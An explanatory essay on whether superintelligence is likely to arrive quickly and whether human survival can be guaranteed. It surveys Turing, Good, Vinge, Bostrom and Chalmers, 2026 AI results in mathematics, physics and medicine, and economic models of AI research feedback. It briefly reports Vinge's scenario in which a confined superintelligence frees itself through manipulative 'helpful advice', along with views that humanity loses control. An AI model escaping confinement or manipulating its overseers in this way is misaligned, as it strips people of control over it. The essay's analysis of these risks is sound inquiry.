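# Is a rapid transition to superintelligence likely, and can human survival be guaranteed?

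## What are the three concerns, and what would answer them?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, strategy, persuasion and the design of AI itself. No such system exists as of December 2026. Several companies are trying to build one. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, list Meta and Alibaba among them, along with Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up with no other product in view. People have argued about the prospect since the early days of computing, and three worries keep coming back:

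1. The arrival claim: superintelligence is likely to emerge, and the passage to it from roughly human-level AI may be quick.
2. The missing-scenario claim: nobody has described a persuasive future in which humans live well alongside it.
3. The no-guarantee claim: nobody can guarantee that humans would survive it.

Someone who puts the odds of human survival at 99 per cent can still accept the no-guarantee claim. The missing-scenario claim is about what people have written down so far, so one good account could overturn it. The arrival claim has several parts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out a common version: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each part combines a view about direction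 with a view about speed and scale, and a reader can accept the direction but reject the speed.

### How AI systems get better

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the network a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures how far off the network's prediction was, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later stages of training reward the network for solving problems and completing tasks. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they have to test a finished system to find out what it can do.

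Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a training run uses, and it requires chips, electricity and time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that, for at least a decade, AI developers have been able to improve performance steadily by using more data and computing power. The other main source of improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. The two gains multiply, so a laboratory that uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

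Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for the stage before superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

The idea of a rapid transition to superintelligence comes from the fact that part of AI research is cognitive work, which AI systems could do themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes progress accelerate sharply. Rendall and colleagues note that the loop could include chip design and manufacture as well as software. Whether it would accelerate or gradually stop depends on how quickly further improvements get harder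 to find.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) contrasts a hard takeoff, which is fast enough to rupture history, with a soft one, which is gradual and produces fairly stable machines that never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. Because this contrast mixes how long a takeoff lasts with what causes it, it is clearer to call a takeoff fast or slow based only on its length and to treat the cause separately.

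Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers, or humanity, intend. Aligning a system with its developers is different from aligning it with humanity, because a system perfectly aligned with a developer who wants to rule the world would be bad for everyone else.

### Why the claims are independent

Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Only the arrival claim would be true if superintelligence arrived in 2029 after a six-month takeoff, its designers had a sound proof of its safety, and people had already worked out an attractive way to live with it. Only the missing-scenario claim would be true if cost and physics stalled AI well short of superintelligence and the designs on paper came with a sound safety proof, but nobody could say what people would do all day in a world that ran on such machines. Only the no-guarantee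 claim would be true if superintelligence remained a remote prospect and people could picture a future with it that almost everyone would choose, but engineers still had no way to limit the chance that a real system would kill its makers.

These cases work because the missing-scenario and no-guarantee claims are about what would follow if somebody built superintelligence, so they can be true even if nobody ever does.

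Expert opinion divides along these lines too. Amadori and colleagues sort it into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon and think whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, which assumes that the builders can control it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect roughly the same pace of development but think humanity will lose control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning civilisation, and their outlooks range from very hopeful to gloomy. The boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp, as the paper concedes, and many experts hedge between them.

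Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, said in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that a safe superintelligent system is possible, though by a long and difficult path that the industry isn't following. He treated coexistence as a further problem that safety wouldn't solve, and asked why people would get out of bed or go to school. He said he keeps asking others to describe how coexistence might work, and "No one is able to do it."

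Survival is also a low bar, because humans could live on but lose lasting influence over their future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected this permanent disempowerment, under a hopefully benevolent AI, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco after three weeks there, which shows that some people hold it but is weak evidence of how many do.

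Whether a takeoff would be fast and whether human survival can be guaranteed are logically independent questions, but they can still be linked in practice. Engineers would have less time to test anything in a takeoff of weeks than in one of decades, so evidence about speed is relevant to how hard it would be to guarantee survival.

### From Turing to Bostrom

In a 1951 radio talk quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Alan Turing said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do." He added that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would "feel greatly humbled". This worry is about human standing, and it applies even if people keep perfect control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme from about the same time, Turing expected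 machines to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Decades later, this became known as the alignment problem.

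Good's better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because it relies on the machine to teach humans how to control it.

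Later writers often drop Good's condition, as Gizmodo pointed out. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about AI, ends the quotation just before it. Writers also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought that both building the machine and failing to build it were dangerous. He also thought it would probably be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't.

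*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) raises all three concerns. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and that the change might then come in "the blink of an eye". He thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequences, and he examined two safeguards, confinement and built-in rules. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers, he wrote, would surely hit on some "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free, given a few years of the prisoner's own time. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would favour unrestricted machines. He considered extinction one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening, given the various ways humans treat animals. He also allowed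 that hardware progress could level off and nothing would ever "wake up", in which case people would probably remember the period as a golden age.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject its modern form. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". He thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, argued that catastrophe was the likely default outcome, and spent much of the book on ways to avert it.

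### What would count as evidence

The arrival claim is open to measurement. In a much-cited series, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do them. Williams reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This trend supports the claim but doesn't settle it, because completing certain software tasks half the time is some way from competence in virtually all cognitive domains. The pace of AI research as machines take over more of it would provide direct evidence on takeoff. If progress didn't speed up even then, the case for an intelligence explosion would be much weaker.

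Forecasts are the other kind of evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates have since moved to earlier dates. How much weight these forecasts deserve depends on how well similar experts have predicted AI progress in the past.

A persuasive scenario would answer the missing-scenario claim, but it is hard to specify what would make one persuasive. In 2020 an initiative of the World Economic Forum brought together more than 150 economists, science-fiction writers and AI experts to imagine good futures in which machines do most of what people now call work. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, report that six visions came out of it, none of them "unambiguously achievable or desirable". This suggests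 that a scenario needs a believable path from the present and should be one that people with different tastes would want to live in. It must also give people reasons for effort, the concern behind Russell's questions about getting out of bed. It must say who holds power and whether humans could change course later, since Teslo complains that even optimistic visions leave little room for self-determination. And it has to feature real superintelligence, not just somewhat better software.

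One scenario that passed would refute the claim, but repeated failures would be weaker evidence for it, since people may not have tried very hard. Russell and Susskind themselves blamed the lack of an agreed goal partly on there being "hardly any conversation about what might be desirable".

Answering the no-guarantee claim would require either a proof of safety under stated assumptions or a demonstrated upper limit on the chance of failure. Russell has worked towards proof, and founded a research centre at Berkeley that advocates "provably beneficial" AI (Fortune, 2026). On the upper limit, he told Whitworth that if society tolerates a one-in-ten-million chance of nuclear meltdown per year, then a tolerable chance of extinction lies between one in 100 million and one in a billion. By his reckoning, present systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same interview gives estimates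 of catastrophe from the heads of Google and Anthropic of 10 and 25 per cent, which would make the gap at least ten million times, wider than he said. These percentages are personal judgements, so they do not prove doom, and even much lower ones would not guarantee survival.

Engineers in other dangerous industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting facts meant to show that a system is safe to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the demands rise steeply with the stakes, and that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". The paper adds that the type of evidence also changes. Engineers can measure a familiar system directly. Where uncertainty is extreme,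 a case the paper explores through the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the support may have to come from structural and theoretical arguments, which are much harder to check.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about who must produce this evidence and what happens if nobody does. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden on those who warn of extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument premise by premise. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation, not science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also considers the feared machine a contradiction, since it would be capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following makes it go wrong. The reconstruction adds a premise that his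 argument depends on but that he left unstated, which is that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. Someone who thinks it more extraordinary that humans could keep permanent control of something far cleverer than themselves will apply the same rule and put the burden on the builders.

Williams starts from a milder form of the same scepticism. In his view, crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs strong support. But he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

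Advocates of precaution begin from that last step. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an essay by Alex Flint that rests on four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically carried existential danger, uncoordinated and profit-driven deployment adds to the risk, and prudence demands precaution. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said in testimony published by openparliament.ca that researchers disagree about which scenario is coming, so public policy should seek a clearer view of what lies ahead and avoid the catastrophic cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and argues for a halt. Its evidence includes a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of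 respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because Andreessen's rule is about what to believe and precaution is about what to permit. A person could think extinction quite unlikely and still demand a safety case, just as an aviation regulator can ask a manufacturer to show that a new aircraft is safe without believing that it will crash. Russell uses the aircraft comparison himself. He says the whole world is about to board an untested plane that will never land, and he thinks nobody should board until everyone is sure the engineers have done their job.

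The underlying conflict is over whether building or waiting should be the default, because that decides whether objectors must first show harm or builders must first show safety. Aviation regulators can use a century of crashes to decide what to require, but superintelligence has no such record. Sceptics take this as a lack of evidence for the danger, while their opponents reply that the first disaster might end humanity. Waiting also has drawbacks, including leaving uncured any diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. And if Good's opening sentence was right that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, those who favour delay must also show that waiting is safe.

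## Is superintelligence possible, and how close are present systems?

The human brain is the main reason to think superintelligence is possible. It is a physical organ that lets people prove theorems, run companies and design computers, so at least one kind of physical system can have general intelligence. Unless general intelligence requires a property that only living tissue can have, engineers could in principle build another generally intelligent system.

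It also seems possible to surpass the human brain. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and their brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

Software has advantages of its own. Engineers can move a program to faster chips, make thousands of copies of it, and pass on what one copy has learned by copying its parameters to the rest. People have to teach each new person almost from scratch. A thousand copies of a competent scientist, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand person-years of thinking every year, though many problems are hard to divide among copies. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence because a faster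 mind isn't necessarily a more intelligent one.

These considerations make superintelligence look possible. They don't show that anyone will find a design that works, or be able to pay for it.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted a version of I. J. Good's reasoning that an opponent could reject only by rejecting a particular step. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

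1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.

It follows that there will be AI++, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because an argument that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it would be nearly empty. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect nothing dramatic in their lifetime.

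Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, if the brain is a machine and people become able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be AI. Second, since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to do so much faster. The second argument is weaker because, as he acknowledged, evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to reproduce.

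The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more accurate simulation would be no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

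The third premise is Good's explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. It relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If instead a 10 per cent gain leads to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started and never reaches superintelligence. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in human ability seem to have huge effects on what people design. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

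He still thought the most likely defeater was motivation, meaning people or machines might choose not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government wouldn't block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

### Is intelligence one thing?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece hosted by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk presenting the argument. The published paper does define them, but its definitions rank systems by intelligence, and many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, since someone can be very good at algebra but bad at judging character.

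Chalmers answered by rebuilding the argument without the concept of intelligence. Suppose that systems with more of some capacity G, perhaps programming skill, can create systems with proportionately more of it. Suppose also that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in another capacity H, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. Then, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will rise with it. This argument needs no common scale of intelligence, and neither does the usual definition of superintelligence, which compares machines with the best humans domain by domain.

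I think this disposes of the charge that superintelligence is incoherent.

Chalmers found it more plausible that programming skill is linked to the ability to do science than to the ability to be happy, and he called the extent of such links an open question. Machines could improve rapidly at programming but stop improving at politics.

### Bodies, culture and missing ingredients

Another objection is that human ability depends on growing up with a body and a culture, and an AI in a data centre would have neither. People learn what objects are by handling them, and they inherit language, tools and institutions that nobody could invent alone.

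But AI systems don't start outside human culture, because developers train them on its written record, and they absorb a lot of it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best systems solved 46 of 50 research problems in physics without web search, although many of the problems require formulas from specialist papers. Knowledge that people never write down is harder to learn this way, and experiments still take time. However, engineers can give machines cameras and hands, and Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on machines lacking bodies. The objection is a better reason to expect slow progress in some domains than to think superintelligence impossible.

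Some philosophers have argued that computers lack something essential. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that people might build a different kind of machine. Penrose thinks the brain uses certain quantum processes, and an artificial system might use them too. Dreyfus argued against the idea that the brain follows symbolic rules, which does not rule out machines that work in other ways, such as the neural networks developers now build.

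John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The argument would fail, however, if non-physical processes helped to control the brain and nobody could reproduce them. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he saw little evidence for this stronger claim.

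A more recent objection is that present systems only recombine their training data, so they can't produce anything new. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof of an open problem can't already be in the data.

### Mathematics in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified it.

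The hypothesis is therefore proved, but the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People can't yet learn much from the result. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

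Humans had a smaller part in solving the invariant subspace problem. It concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still have well-behaved lengths and angles. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample by an internal Claude model, so the answer is no. The company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a fresh rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem and isn't about the broader class of Banach spaces,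 where mathematicians already had counterexamples.

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often a system fails than famous successes do. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code.

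One success in eleven is a better result than it sounds, because these were research problems. It makes it hard to argue that present systems only recombine existing ideas, unless what mathematicians do also counts as recombination. The results are much weaker evidence that the systems can choose worthwhile problems, since people supplied the questions.

### Physics and medicine

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. The team gave the problems to AI agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to search the web or to write and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned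 out to be in the experts' own solutions.

The problems were what the paper calls "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Each agent took the test only once under each set of conditions, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. More importantly, before physicists can do a calculation with a definite answer, someone has to build a theory, think of a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. In the team's experience, current agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to a related but easier one when they get stuck. The team couldn't quantify this impression, but it would help explain why agents hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

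In medicine, a study in *Science* on 22 October tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on simulated cases. The system had to ask for information, order tests and decide when it had enough information to make a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

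The study behind Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), tested less than the title suggests. It compared the system with individual physicians, although a hospital would often send a very hard case to a team of specialists. No real patients took part, so the study doesn't show whether the system would improve anyone's treatment or health. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston but has given no start date. In an earlier *Science* study, however, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

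Less favorable medical results need the same scrutiny. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers a study in which models were much better at naming the final disease than at listing plausible candidates. But Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* makes clear that the researchers had disabled reasoning and web search, and that the best models they tested were Grok 4 and GPT-5. Both models were well behind the leaders by late 2026.

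### Where ability drops off

The best systems still guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the figure at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that nearly aced the physics test. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These are shares of the questions a model fails to get right, not of all its answers. The wide spread suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model and isn't an unavoidable flaw of the technology.

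Open-ended work is a bigger weakness. For *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) had 42 physicists turn their own research into 56 tasks. An agent received the sort of brief a senior scientist gives at the start of a project, then had to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. To pass, it needed correct numerical results and a paper that met every requirement the physicist considered essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4 per cent of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 per cent.

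So the same model can score 98 per cent on one physics test and 23 per cent on another. When the physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, they found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48 per cent and poor expert intuition in 34 per cent. Ignorance of physics explains little of the gap between the two scores. In a typical lapse, an agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption, so the check could not expose the error. In others, an agent kept adjusting the wrong part of a program or failed to see which source of experimental error mattered most.

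The test was harsh in some ways. Agents had ten hours for each task, while the original projects had taken the physicists about 270 days on average, and no humans attempted the tasks under the same limit. An AI reviewer graded the papers, and the human audit found that nine of 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra had been failed unfairly. Scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 7.1 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon almost never bluffs but passed only 8.3 per cent, so a model can avoid bluffing and still usually fail.

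### Why narrow successes don't settle it

Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and nobody thinks they are close to superintelligence. The 2026 results are more impressive partly because they come from general-purpose models. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra worked on problems ranging from fluid flow to black holes without special preparation. That breadth is some evidence for the links between capacities that Chalmers's argument depends on.

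These successes don't amount to superintelligence, because they come mostly on problems where someone has already posed a clear question and the answer is easy to check. Superintelligence would also have to beat the best humans at strategy, persuasion and deciding what is worth doing, where feedback is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. The two physics tests show that performance on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another, even within one subject. Present systems are superhuman at some intellectual work and well short of experts at other work, so an average would misrepresent both.

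However, the weaknesses of today's systems are poor grounds for calling superintelligence impossible. A claim that machines will never do something has to hold for every method people might later invent, and a single success would disprove it. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem showed that no machine could equal the human mind. Machine-found proofs don't refute his argument, which is about what minds can do in principle, but it is now a poor basis for predicting whether a human or a machine will prove the next theorem.

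This record is slightly unfair to the sceptics, because a prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed by any date. Optimists, including Good, have also made poor predictions. Even people close to the technology find it hard to tell how near a success is. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis without success, though it had made progress on a related problem. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof. It may have been right about those techniques, but Alpöge and Claude had a proof just over three months later.

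## Would AI that improves AI make progress accelerate?

Economists study how much more researchers discover in a field when they do more research, a question closely related to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. In recent years, several economists have applied their methods to AI software.

Few people dispute that AI now helps to improve AI, but they disagree about how strong this feedback is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its development work to its models, though they can't yet build a successor on their own. Inconsistent terminology has made the disagreement harder to settle. METR (2026) notes that some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for feedback that needs no humans or that makes growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham,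 Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and chips stays fixed.

### More researchers, harder problems

If a company's AI systems did all of its research, it could speed up that research with a fixed number of chips by improving its software efficiency, the amount of useful work it gets from each unit of computing. Doubling that efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which would double the research done each month. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling takes more work than the last.

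The returns parameter, r, measures how quickly the work gets harder. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research that has gone into the software so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, the company has to quadruple cumulative effort to double efficiency once.

In general, doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the company also does research twice as fast as it did at the same stage of the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

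With r = 2, this multiple is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take about eight and a half months, six months, and a little over four months. All the doublings together, however many there are, would take less than 41 months. Efficiency would be up a thousandfold after about 40 months, and the formula would make it infinite some five weeks later. Nothing real can be infinitely efficient, so some limit must take effect first, but the formula implies that progress keeps accelerating until then.

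With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes two years, the third takes four and the tenth takes 512. Efficiency keeps rising by the same amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking proportion of the total.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
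| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 21 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but large gains can still take years. At r = 1.2, each doubling is only 11 per cent shorter than the last, and a thousandfold gain takes more than six years from this starting point.

Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a version of the model that allows for this. In this version, the growth rate of efficiency A is θA^(−β)E^λ, where E is current research effort, β captures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ captures how much a bigger research force adds at any one time. Then r is λ/β. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1, but a low λ makes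 the acceleration gentler. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, compared with 0.71 in the simpler model.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Once machines do all the research, the value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is at the start. The switch to machines could itself cause a large jump in speed. Suppose automation cuts the time for the first doubling to one month. Even at r = 0.83, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the company would get a thousandfold gain in about 21 months. The same gain would take more than six years at the recent pace of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues take to be a tripling each year.

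So a fast takeoff could happen without an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a "reproduction number", which compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly research gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the process feeds on itself. A process can also start to feed on itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

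There is also reason to doubt the most extreme curves. In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling takes about 12 hours, far less time than it takes to train a leading model today. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. He argues that recent economic models make such growth look easier to achieve than it is. He also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if each generation took a month and multiplied capability by two, then four, then eight, and so on, capability would eventually outgrow any exponential curve but still be finite on every date.

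This does little to rule out a rapid transition. Superintelligence requires only a finite improvement, and the lack of a vertical asymptote might not matter to people living through one of Ord's intermediate curves.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Research in most fields has returns well below the threshold. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated r at about 0.32 for the whole United States economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. At 0.32, doubling efficiency takes nearly nine times the cumulative research effort.

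Software appears to do better. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it improves the program's rating. Epoch AI converted the rating gains into equivalent gains in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.12, so this is weak evidence against an explosion, and only if improving AI resembles improving a chess program.

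Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming and programs that solve logical constraints. Its central estimate was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. Each estimate used a single average rate of progress over several years and measured research effort by the number of people who had published relevant papers. The model depends on the cost of running AI researchers, but the vision data measure the cost of training and the reinforcement-learning data measure how much experience a system needs. Epoch AI put more weight on chess because the data were better.

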